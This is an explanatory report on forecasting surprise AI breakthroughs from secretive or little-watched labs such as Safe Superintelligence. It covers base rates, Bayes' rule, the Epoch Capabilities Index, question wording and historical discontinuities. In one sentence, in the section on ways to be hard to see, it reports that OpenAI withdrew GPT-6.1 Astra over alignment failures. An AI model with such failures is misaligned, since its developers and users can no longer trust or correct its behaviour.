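# Forecasting surprise breakthroughs from less visible AI research programmes

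## What a surprise breakthrough is and which programmes are hard to see

A surprise breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI) is a large technical advance that forecasters did not expect. The worry usually attaches to laboratories whose work outsiders cannot follow: a start-up that has raised billions of dollars and published nothing, for instance, or a group inside a large company that keeps its best model to itself. Outsiders cannot know what such a group will discover. They can still put a probability on its discovering something big, roughly as an insurer prices fire cover without knowing which house will burn. (The comparison flatters the forecaster. Insurers have records of millions of houses, and the world has had a few dozen laboratories of this sort.)

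A breakthrough is an advance well above the level projected for that date from the earlier trend on a stated measure. A surprise is an outcome that forecasters had put on record as unlikely. Either can happen without the other. If an obscure company took first place with a model exactly on the existing trend, the surprise would be about who leads, and the model would not be a breakthrough. If insiders leaked a real jump months ahead and forecasters updated their forecasts in time, the release would no longer be a surprise, though it would still be a breakthrough.

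A less visible programme is AI research that few outsiders watch, or whose methods and results outsiders cannot follow through papers, models or products. Such a programme need not be secret, and a surprise need not come from secret research. Anthropic is about as closely watched as an AI company can be, and in November 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this was above the trend for reasoning models released before GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of that September. Whether the score was also a surprise depends on the forecasts people had recorded in October.

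Secretive, well-funded programmes can also produce ordinary models. Reflection AI, a start-up founded in March 2024, had raised about $4.6 billion by the time it released its first open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anybody can download) on 16 October 2026. The model, Beam 1.0, scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, another composite of tests, when fifth place stood at 54. These figures come from *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a set of forecasts by the forecasting company FutureSearch. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, did no better with its model, Inkling, which ranked thirteenth of roughly a hundred at its debut and scores about 25 on the index's present scale.

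### Three ways to be hard to see

Some start-ups publish nothing, and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the best-funded of those that FutureSearch follows. Leading laboratories also have unreleased work. For example, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #188* that OpenAI had to pull GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of alignment failures. Other teams publish a good deal but have few readers, as the Chinese start-up DeepSeek did before early 2025. A year later, Fortune (2026) listed it with Moonshot AI among young companies whose models could compete.

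These cases leave a forecaster with very different evidence. For SSI, there is information about money, chips and staff, but nothing technical. For unreleased work at OpenAI or Anthropic, there is a long run of earlier models, plus leaks, which is how outsiders judged Anthropic's Mythos before its release, according to FutureSearch. A team like the early DeepSeek publishes its papers, so forecasters only have to read them, which is easy, at least in principle.

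They also have different effects on an outsider's chances of overtaking the leaders. A hidden model at OpenAI, if anything, makes overtaking harder, because the score to beat may rise without warning.

### The neolabs and Safe Superintelligence

Many of the start-ups that are hard to see are what investors and journalists call neolabs, research-first AI companies that raise money before they have a product and usually have well-known researchers as founders. Estimates of their number vary. The Economist counted 29 that had started over two years and had raised a combined $23 billion, according to Singh's October 2026 article *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40 companies and $40 billion over three years, but Radical Ventures has a financial interest in neolabs. It co-led the $1.2 billion seed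 round of Discovery Loop, which Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean and three colleagues founded in August 2026, as Inc. Russia reported. In January, Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* had put the number of neolabs "in the dozens".

The Economist also found that less than 35 per cent of its 29 companies, or ten at most, had released a commercial offering. Slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration, which leaves thirteen or fourteen with no public code. So not every neolab is a less visible programme. For example, Thinking Machines sells a tool called Tinker for customising models, and anyone can test Inkling.

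Investors do not seem to mind the lack of products. Flapping Airplanes, which looks for ways to train models with less data and computing power, raised $180 million in January 2026 and then $1 billion later that year without a product on sale, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. Mint attributes investors' interest partly to the search for the next OpenAI, which also began as a research laboratory, and partly to a belief among many top researchers that models like ChatGPT and Claude have hit a dead end. The leading companies dispute that belief.

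Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the extreme case. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning a system that far exceeds human abilities and stays safe. Gross left for Meta in mid-2025, and Sutskever became chief executive. SSI has about 50 staff and offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

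Safe Superintelligence's total funding is hard to state exactly. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* counts $8 billion over three rounds: $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and $5 billion from the chip maker Nvidia in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives "more than $7 billion". The Nvidia figure comes from press reports such as eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026), because neither company published the amount.

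NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had entered a partnership with SSI after "rare access" to the lab's research, and that access to its Vera Rubin systems would raise SSI's computing power by an order of magnitude. Until then SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. The article also includes one of the few hints about the research itself, Sutskever's remark that it concerns overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions.

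As of mid-November 2026, SSI had released no model, product or paper, and a rumoured August launch had not happened. An outsider therefore has to judge the company by its famous founder, its large funding, more than two years of silence, and an endorsement from a supplier that was both buying its shares and selling it chips.

### Base rates, odds, Bayes' rule and calibration

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases. Going by The Economist's figures, for example, someone who knows only that a company is a neolab should put the chance that it has something on sale at about a third.

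The set of past cases is the reference class, and the choice of class can matter more than anything that comes after it. SSI is a neolab. It is also one of the thousand-plus start-ups with valuations of $1 billion or more that Mint mentions, most of which presumably sell something. The same company gets a chance of about a third from one class and a much higher one from the other. (SSI in fact sells nothing, so here the narrower class was the better guide.)

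Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. They carry the same information as a probability but are easier to update. A probability of 5 per cent corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two converts the odds back to a probability, in this case 1/20, or 5 per cent.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on those odds. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence:

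$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a silent laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of holding a model as good as the world's top five, and is then reported to have placed a very large chip order. If 60 per cent of laboratories with such a model would place an order like that, and 20 per cent of those without one would, the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds that the laboratory has such a model rise from 1:19 to 3:19, which is a probability of 3/22, or about 14 per cent.

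Counting cases gives the same answer and may be easier to trust. Out of 1,000 such laboratories, 50 have the model, and 30 of those place the order. Of the 950 without it, 190 also place the order. So 30 of the 220 orders come from laboratories with the model. A large chip order raises the estimate only from 5 per cent to 14 because well-funded laboratories without the model also buy chips.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of fifty events a 10 per cent chance, about five should happen. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so a single event that happens after a 10 per cent forecast is little evidence that the forecaster was wrong. A forecaster can also be well calibrated by always repeating the correct base rate, but those forecasts give no information about the particular case.

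### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

From here on, this report measures "well above the trend" using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale of general capability.

A plain average would not work, because few models have taken all the tests and the tests differ in difficulty. An old model and a new one may not even share a useful test: the new one gets nearly everything right on the old tests, and the old one gets nearly everything wrong on the new ones. A model from the years between that took both sets can link them. Epoch AI does the linking with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model m has a capability C_m, each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b, and in the standard form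 of such a model the expected score is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where α_b sets how steeply the score climbs as capability rises. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The fitting procedure looks for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores at once, and the fitted C_m, after rescaling, is the ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the research paper behind the index, lists the detection of rapid accelerations in capability among its uses, which is more or less the job it has here.

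Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* defines the scale by convention, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a score of 174 does not mean "16 per cent more capable than GPT-5". Differences between scores are easier to interpret. Those two models are 20 points apart and came out about fourteen months apart. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored eight points higher about two months later. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken five or six months.

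The lead can also be narrow. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra at 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On mathematics alone Astra set a record of 170, while on software engineering it trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167. The margin of error matters when gaps are this small, and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes how Epoch AI changed its method partly to make its estimates of that margin better justified. A single general score can also miss a laboratory that is far ahead in one field, since that laboratory could still never lead the index. FutureSearch makes a similar point about AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company, whose models of the physical world would barely register on a leaderboard of text tasks.

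### Who needs the number

The most pressing use of these forecasts in 2026 concerns proposals that the leading laboratories slow down together. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and shared safety standards that do not put cautious developers at a disadvantage. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it calls "a real competitive cost", and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has published a second essay on pacing the frontier with a five-part plan for legislation, summarised in thezvi's *AI #197*. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) thinks the world should probably slow down now, and that this would require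 international coordination, among other things.

The value of such an agreement depends a lot on who is outside it. Suppose the leaders pause for six months and the nearest outsider is a year behind. If the outsider keeps its usual pace, it will still be six months behind when the pause ends, and the leaders will have given up half their lead to do safety work. Now suppose that a laboratory whose work is hidden is already level with them. The same pause would put it in first place, with whatever safety practices it has. If the chance of such a laboratory is very small, a deal among three companies may be enough for a while. If it is 20 per cent, the deal has to include companies that publish nothing, and someone has to be able to inspect them.

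Governments deciding which laboratories to inspect first need the same estimate, and investors act on one whether or not they write it down. FutureSearch argues that funders of neolabs are in effect betting that progress in today's language models will level off, because otherwise the leaders' advantage in money and computing power should grow.

### The running question

This report uses one question to illustrate the method throughout: will a developer other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold the top score on the ECI at any time before 1 January 2028?

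The question is an imperfect stand-in for the worry about hidden laboratories. It is too broad because Meta is not one of the three, so a Meta model in first place would resolve it as yes even though Meta is not hidden. (Meta's Muse Wonder came out in October 2026 with excellent benchmark results, though thezvi, in *AI #190*, found their presentation suspect.) It is also too narrow, since a laboratory that never lets anyone test its model cannot get a score. But the question has a public measure and a fixed date.

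The forecaster first settles the wording of the question, because a base rate is useless until it is clear which past events would have counted. The next step is to find base rates for how often technical progress jumps and for who has produced the jumps in AI. These describe an average laboratory, so the forecaster adjusts them for a given laboratory's computing power, staff, money and method, then uses Bayes' rule to account for silence, rumours and leaks. The forecaster then adds up the small chances across laboratories, allowing for how far they depend on each other, because the total can matter even if no single outsider is likely to make the breakthrough. The last step is to check the tail, the outcomes of low probability and large effect, where a forecaster can easily write 1 per cent or 4 per cent without being able to defend the difference.

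## Writing a question that can be settled when a laboratory publishes nothing

The question "Will laboratory X make a breakthrough?" is recorded as Yes only if three things happen. The laboratory has to make the advance, the public has to hear of it through publication or a leak, and outsiders then have to confirm the claim. People who answer with a single number mostly have the first event in mind, but their score depends on all three.

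Write A for the advance, D for disclosure and C for confirmation, all before the deadline. Then

$$P(\text{Yes})=P(A)\times P(D\mid A)\times P(C\mid A,D)$$

where the bar means "given". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of making the advance. If it does, there is a 50 per cent chance that the public hears of it in time, and if the public hears, an 80 per cent chance that outsiders confirm it in time. The product is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.04. So a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, could stand at 4 per cent while every trader in it puts the chance of the advance at 10 per cent.

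To recover the chance of the advance from the market price, a forecaster divides by the other two factors, and outsiders know least about the chance of disclosure. A price of 4 per cent implies a chance of about 6 per cent that the laboratory makes the advance if the chance of disclosure is 90 per cent, but 25 per cent if the chance of disclosure is 20 per cent.

The formula also assumes that nobody settles the question as Yes by mistake. If judges accepted a false rumour in 1 per cent of the cases where there was no advance, that would add 0.9 percentage points to the 4 per cent, and nearly a fifth of all Yes answers would be wrong. Loosening the standard of proof to catch secret advances therefore risks more of these errors, and they make up a larger share of Yes answers when the advance is rarer.

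### Five choices in the wording

A question should first define its measure, because the scale can change. FutureSearch notes that Inkling's score on the Artificial Analysis index fell from 41 at its debut to 25 because Artificial Analysis changed the scale. That change would have made a bet that Thinking Machines' next model would pass 40 much harder to win. A question can avoid this problem by naming the edition of the index or by asking about rank. It should also name whoever computes the score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview used the company's own version of the ECI, and a day after publication Anthropic changed the labels so that readers would not confuse that version with the public leaderboard.

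A "top five" threshold needs care because one developer can hold several places. When FutureSearch made one of its forecasts for SSI, models from Anthropic and OpenAI filled all five, so a newcomer could have been the third-best developer and still have missed the list. "Release" also needs a definition. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company offers Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations but sells Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with extra safeguards, to everyone. Small differences in criteria can decide a bet. In 2025, prediction markets put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad that year at under 20 per cent. OpenAI then announced a gold-level score, but the markets had used slightly stricter criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

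The question writer has to specify which of the three events must happen by the deadline. "By the end of 2027" could mean that the laboratory has the model by that date, or that the public knows it does. For a company like SSI, the two events may be years apart.

Then someone has to judge. One market, which Mantic's *Details of SSI's research and technology will leak to the public* mirrors, asks whether details of SSI's work will leak in 2026 and whether the big laboratories will change their research plans as a result. The Forbes columnist Rob Toews made that prediction. The market's creator has promised to settle it however Toews does, even if the creator disagrees, so the man who made the prediction also marks it. (The market stood at 37 per cent. Since a Yes needs both parts, its traders should think a leak on its own at least that likely.)

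Some claims are harder to judge than others. For OpenAI's Olympiad result, three former medallists graded the proofs and agreed on 35 points out of 42, according to the announcement that the programmer Simon Willison reposted, but OpenAI had run the test itself. In September 2026 OpenAI announced on a press call that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, before it had published the proof, The Next Web reported. It then posted the paper with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Two weeks later NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but could learn little from it. Proofs are about the easiest claims to confirm, and no computer check exists for the claim that a hidden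 model is the best in the world.

AI systems can also settle forecasting questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI research agents write 1,499 questions and then settle them several months later. This method suits events that leave a public record. An agent looking for a secret model will probably find nothing, so it can only apply whatever rule the question includes for that case.

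The last choice, which question writers often leave out, is how to resolve the question if the laboratory publishes nothing. The question can resolve as No, be voided, or stay open for late evidence. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, partly addresses this in one prediction by adding that the AI need not be public "as long as it's confirmed to exist". A forecaster would still want to know whose confirmation counts.

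### What happens to track records when silence counts as No

Among a hundred laboratories like the one in the example, ten on average make the advance, and four of those ten end as a confirmed Yes. If silence counts as No, the record shows four successes in a hundred. A forecaster who gave each laboratory a 4 per cent chance then looks perfectly calibrated, and one who correctly gave each 10 per cent seems to have exaggerated by a factor of two and a half.

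The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, leads to the same verdict. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with Yes as 1 and No as 0, so lower is better:

| Forecast for each laboratory | Score if silence counts as No (4 Yes) | Score if every advance came to light (10 Yes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.0420 | 0.0900 |
| 4 per cent | 0.0384 | 0.0936 |

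The forecaster who was right about the laboratories loses in the middle column and wins in the last.

Four per cent is a sound answer to the literal question, but people go wrong when they reuse the record for other purposes, such as taking 4 per cent as the base rate of breakthroughs at secretive laboratories or ignoring the first forecaster next time. The distortion is also worst for the laboratories that people worry about most. An open laboratory with a 6 per cent chance of making the advance, which always publishes and faces the same 80 per cent chance of confirmation, would have a 4.8 per cent chance of a Yes. It would therefore look more likely to make the advance than the secretive laboratory, whose real chance is 10 per cent.

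Voiding every question on which the laboratory stays silent is not much better, because then only disclosed advances and disproved claims are scored. Keeping the question open longer helps, but it ties up traders' money and delays everyone's score. An easy improvement is to record a No based on evidence that there was no advance separately from a No given because nobody learned anything.

### Three questions about Safe Superintelligence

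FutureSearch asks about SSI in three ways, and the answers measure different things.

One question is whether SSI will "publicly release or announce any AI model, product, or public research demonstration" before 1 January 2027. On 14 November 2026 FutureSearch (2026) put the probability at 5 per cent, compared with 8 per cent in its earlier article and 38 per cent in August. A single technical report from SSI would resolve the question Yes, even if it described a failed idea, but FutureSearch specifies that reports about the company do not count. Because the question measures only whether SSI discloses something, it would resolve No if SSI had built a model better than everyone else's and kept it secret.

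Another question concerns the form of SSI's first public release by 31 December 2028. FutureSearch's article gives 42 per cent to nothing at all, 30 per cent to a research publication or demonstration, 21 per cent to a hosted model or a programming interface for developers, 4 per cent to an enterprise product and 3 per cent to a consumer product. The question's own page, with text from November 2026, has FutureSearch (2026) at 38, 29, 24, 5 and 4 per cent. This is still a forecast of disclosure, but it is more useful here because outsiders can test a model and cannot test a paper. The last three categories add up to 28 per cent in the article and 33 per cent on the page. So the chance that SSI's first release is something Epoch AI could even try to score is about a third at most, with a deadline a year later than the running question's. (A model could of course follow a paper before the deadline.)

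The third question, when SSI will first have a "frontier model", comes closest to asking about the advance itself. If a laboratory releases its models, FutureSearch counts one as frontier when it ranks in the top five of a recognised index. If the laboratory does not release them, credible reporting and independent expert assessment must establish that a model is in that class. Nvidia's praise for SSI's research would not qualify, because it endorses a direction of research rather than an existing model. This wording covers secret models, but the question still resolves to the date of confirmation. FutureSearch warns that SSI's secrecy could delay confirmation for years after the company had succeeded internally.

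FutureSearch expects leaks and expert assessment to settle this question, as it says they did for Mythos. That precedent seems optimistic, because SSI might not publish test results or give its model to outside testers. Anthropic did both for Mythos, with a system card of more than 240 pages and outside testers, some of them in government.

The three forecasts are also hard to reconcile on one point. The article describes SSI reaching a frontier model around April 2031 without showing the public anything along the way, but it also gives a 58 per cent chance that SSI shows something by the end of 2028. Total silence until then is the most likely single category, but its probability is only 42 per cent.

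These numbers come from FutureSearch, which sells forecasts. Its product page, *Forecast*, lists prices of 9 to 20 cents at the default setting and $1.20 for high effort. AI agents research each question and produce a probability with a written rationale. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes such a forecaster as usually a model like ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that walks it through a long research process. The rationale for the question on SSI's first release ends with an increase in the chance of no release, because of a wider expectation of secrecy and mergers. A human author then comments on the results in the articles.

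None of this makes the forecasts bad, and the published wordings are more careful than most. But the company has a commercial interest in looking accurate, and the link for its "independently measured" accuracy leads to its own evaluation site. An outsider can take 5 per cent as a reasonable estimate for the 2026 question without relying on the difference between 5 and 8 per cent.

### How long leading laboratories have held results back

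The chance of disclosure before a deadline depends on how long laboratories wait before disclosing a result. Four cases have usable dates. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says when GPT-4's training ended, and Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported the launch. The Decoder (2025) covered the Olympiad result as it came out. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview dates the model's first internal use. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a day-by-day account for the mathematics model of autumn 2026.

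| Model | Internal date | Public date | Delay | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training ended August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About seven months | Same day |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | July 2025, at that year's Olympiad | 19 July 2025 | Days | Not for "many months" |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Six weeks | None; selected partners only |
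| OpenAI's mathematics model | Proof found 5 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | Three days | Still unreleased on 6 October |

These delays are measured from different starting points. OpenAI began training the mathematics model on 28 August, and the public heard of it eleven days later, whereas the delay for GPT-4 is measured from the end of training. OpenAI also began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, so some outsiders knew about the model long before the launch. A leak exposed Mythos shortly before Anthropic announced it, according to a developer's personal blog (alexcloudstar, *Claude Mythos*, 2026).

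In the two mathematics cases the news came out within days, but outsiders could not test the models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the Olympiad result with the warning about "many months" that Redwood Research quotes. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* reported that in November of that year an OpenAI researcher was still promising a "much better version" in the coming months. The 2026 mathematics model had produced 722 manuscripts by early October and was still internal, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. A question that required a public test score would have missed both models while they stayed inside the company.

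These delays give a rough value for the disclosure factor. The period from mid-November 2026 to the end of 2027 is about thirteen and a half months. Suppose a laboratory is equally likely to make its advance at any point in that period, always releases the model eventually, and never leaks. If it waits seven months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, only an advance in the first six and a half months becomes public before the deadline, so the factor is about 48 per cent. If it waits six weeks, the factor is about 90 per cent.

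Both values are probably too high for a laboratory like SSI. The table can only contain published results, since a result that a company is still hiding has no public date. It also covers two companies that like to announce their results. OpenAI had already published an internal model's attempts at ten research problems that February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), and a disproof of a geometry conjecture that May. Such news brings OpenAI customers and prestige, whereas SSI has raised billions without any.

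### The running question in full

The first version relies only on public scores:

> Will a developer other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at any time before 1 January 2028? The question opens in November 2026. It settles as Yes if, after it opens and before 1 January 2028 (UTC), Epoch AI's public list shows a model from another developer with a higher central estimate than every model from those three. A tie does not count, but a lead counts even if the margins of error overlap. The edition of the index in use on the day applies, regardless of later recalculations. The developer is the company that did most of the training. Google includes Google DeepMind, and a laboratory that one of the three companies buys counts as part of the buyer from the day the purchase closes. If Epoch AI stops publishing the index before a Yes, the question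 is void. In every other case, including when a laboratory publishes nothing, it settles as No.

The rule about central estimates is needed because requiring a clear statistical lead could leave no laboratory in first place for months. The rule about purchases is needed because a small laboratory is likely to leave the contest by being bought.

The second version admits credible reports of unreleased models:

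> The question also settles as Yes if evidence that appears before 1 January 2029 shows that, between the opening and 1 January 2028, another developer had a model, released or unreleased, that would have beaten the highest score then on Epoch AI's public list. The evidence must include either test results from the developer or reports from two news organisations with separate sources. It must also include a written assessment by an expert who has no financial tie to the developer and has used the model or examined its raw results. The organiser names three judges at the opening, and they decide by majority. If no such evidence appears, the question settles as No, and the organiser records that nobody disclosed anything.

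The extra year for evidence is longer than any delay in the table. Requiring an outside expert guards against false rumours, which could otherwise lead to a large share of the Yes answers.

The second version's remaining defect is that it compares a hidden model with the best public one, because outsiders cannot compare two hidden models. In the second week of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the public index, and OpenAI said it had an internal model that was "significantly more capable". If a rival had secretly built a model slightly better than Astra, the question would have resolved Yes, even though that model would have been less capable than OpenAI's internal one.

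Any Yes under the first version is also a Yes under the second, so the second probability cannot be lower than the first. A forecaster who gives the two versions 5 and 7 per cent sees a 2 per cent chance that a leader will not reach the top of the public list before the deadline but will come to light by the end of 2028.

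## How often technical progress jumps

Before asking which laboratory might leap ahead, a forecaster needs to know how often technical progress jumps. Most of the evidence comes from outside AI. The largest collection is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group AI Impacts last revised substantially in April 2020. Its researchers searched the histories of ships, bridges, explosives, chess programs and much else for what they call discontinuities, moments when a record moved much further than its past would have suggested.

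### AI Impacts' search through history

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record had been rising by two units a year and reached 600 units five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

The researchers ignored jumps of ten years or less. They called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate, longer ones large, and both kinds substantial. They also judged by eye whether each jump clearly broke with the earlier trend, and called it robust if it did. A noisy or patchy record can produce a calculated jump of a century that would not surprise anyone who saw the graph.

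To find cases, they collected suggestions from their own reading, online searches and members of the public. For each one they looked for a measure with historical data, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day for Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They ended up with 21 case studies and 38 trends:

| | All substantial | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
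| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

The 88 discontinuities come from only 63 events, because one event can appear in several trends. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for example, set speed records for both passengers and military payloads. Ten of the 63 events produced a large and robust jump in at least one trend.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, is one of the ten large jumps. Before it, messages from New York to London went by ship and took over a week. The cable worked for about a month and could carry 98 words in 16 hours, which AI Impacts counts as 2,085 years of progress for a short message. But *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) notes that a ship was still faster for anything over about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons are another of the ten. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the strength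 of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. However, AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had a large and robust jump. AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are, because it picked trends that looked likely to contain them. The researchers may also have missed jumps because they followed some trends for only a short time, but this bias is smaller. Grace, who led the work, concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

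The frequency of discontinuities depends heavily on the type of measure. Sixteen of the trends measured product features that are desirable but not the main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. Six others measured something closer to a product's purpose and had two discontinuities in total, neither large. The ECI is more like this second group, so 32 per cent is probably too high for it even before correcting for the choice of cases, although six trends is a small sample.

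Four of the ten big events came from three trends in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Grace explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903 but could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean until 1919, so sixteen years of improvement appeared in the record at once. Anyone following aircraft speed and range could have predicted the jump. A hidden laboratory could produce the same pattern on a public index, because its progress would not appear there until its first release.

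The study includes two AI trends, and neither jumped more than ten years ahead of its previous course. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that Grace called a point four years ahead of the trend "eye-catching". AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of its trend, but that trend covered only two years.

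These results are less reassuring than they look, because a company could completely change the order of the laboratories with a jump far smaller than AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. At the pace between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, ten years of progress would be about 170 ECI points, and a laboratory can take first place with a lead of one point. Even a secret government project might not reach the threshold. When the largest AI projects cost about $100 million, one researcher calculated that a sudden trillion-dollar project would be slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power.

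### Sempere's prior for an ordinary technology

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, a list that wasn't made with jumps in mind. He judged each one mostly from its encyclopaedia entry. He thought that 19 had seen a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24 per cent of the 50 technologies. These were quick judgements by one person, and he suspected that his interest in the subject had led him to find too many discontinuities.

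He then estimated how many of the twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. About a third of AI Impacts' trends had a large and robust jump, so he assumed a third of his twelve would too. That makes four technologies in 50, or 8 per cent, which he rounded to about 10 per cent.

AI Impacts replied that its 32 per cent was a share of strong candidates, because its researchers had already thrown out the weak suggestions. Sempere's survey was closer to measuring how many technologies become strong candidates. AI Impacts had also studied eight of Sempere's 50 technologies, seven of which he had rated as plausible big discontinuities. It had found large and robust jumps in three of those seven, which it gave as 42 per cent, so 32 per cent looked too low for the way Sempere was using it.

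The reply also gave a reason for a lower estimate. Sempere's entries are categories, ranging from ones as broad as robotics to ones as narrow as condoms. A broad category contains many technologies, so it will probably have a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare in each of them. Sempere answered that the sample was too small to worry about, since a true rate of 32 per cent would produce three hits in eight about 27 per cent of the time.

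Choosing 32 or 42 per cent hardly changes Sempere's estimate, which is four or five technologies out of 50. How AI is classified matters much more. If AI is like a random entry in Wikipedia's list, its chance of ever having a large and robust jump is 8 to 10 per cent. If it is a broad field that already looks like a strong candidate, a view AI Impacts thought plausible, the chance is 42 per cent. But in that case the jump could come in a part of the field that few people worry about, such as cancer diagnosis.

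None of these figures is a yearly rate. A technology can have a 10 per cent chance of a jump over its whole history and almost no chance of one next year. To estimate a yearly rate, Sempere took the technologies that had big jumps and measured the time to the first one, counting from 1750 or from when the technology began, whichever was later. The average was 88 years, or roughly a 1 per cent chance per year. Multiplying this by the 10 per cent of technologies that have such a jump at all gives 0.1 per cent a year. For AI, he raised the 10 per cent to 30 per cent and the 1 per cent to 2 per cent, which gives 0.6 per cent a year, but he said he had not made these adjustments in a principled way.

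The 88-year average is fragile. It comes from eleven waits of between 13 and 163 years, and it can include only technologies that have already jumped. It also depends on the choice of start date. If each wait is counted from the first mention of the technology, the average is 1,055 years and the yearly rate falls by a factor of more than ten.

### Record improvements on AI benchmarks

In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, with data up to November 2021, and asked how large the next improvement tends to be. They had developed their method on speedrunning, where people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, because speedrunners break records much more often than machine-learning researchers do.

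Their model for the benchmarks is

$$\log\big(\sigma^{-1}(R_{c,t})-\sigma^{-1}(R_{c,t+1})\big)=\alpha_c+\beta_c\log t+\varepsilon_{c,t}$$

- R_{c,t} is the error rate of the t-th record on benchmark c, so a lower value is better.
- σ⁻¹ turns an error rate p into log(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of its odds. On this scale, halving an error rate of 2 per cent counts for about as much as halving one of 4 per cent, although it removes fewer percentage points.
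- The left-hand side as a whole is therefore the logarithm of the size of the next improvement.
- α_c sets how large improvements on that benchmark are to begin with.
- β_c sets how quickly they shrink as the number of past records grows. A negative value means diminishing returns.
- ε_{c,t} is chance, drawn from a normal distribution.
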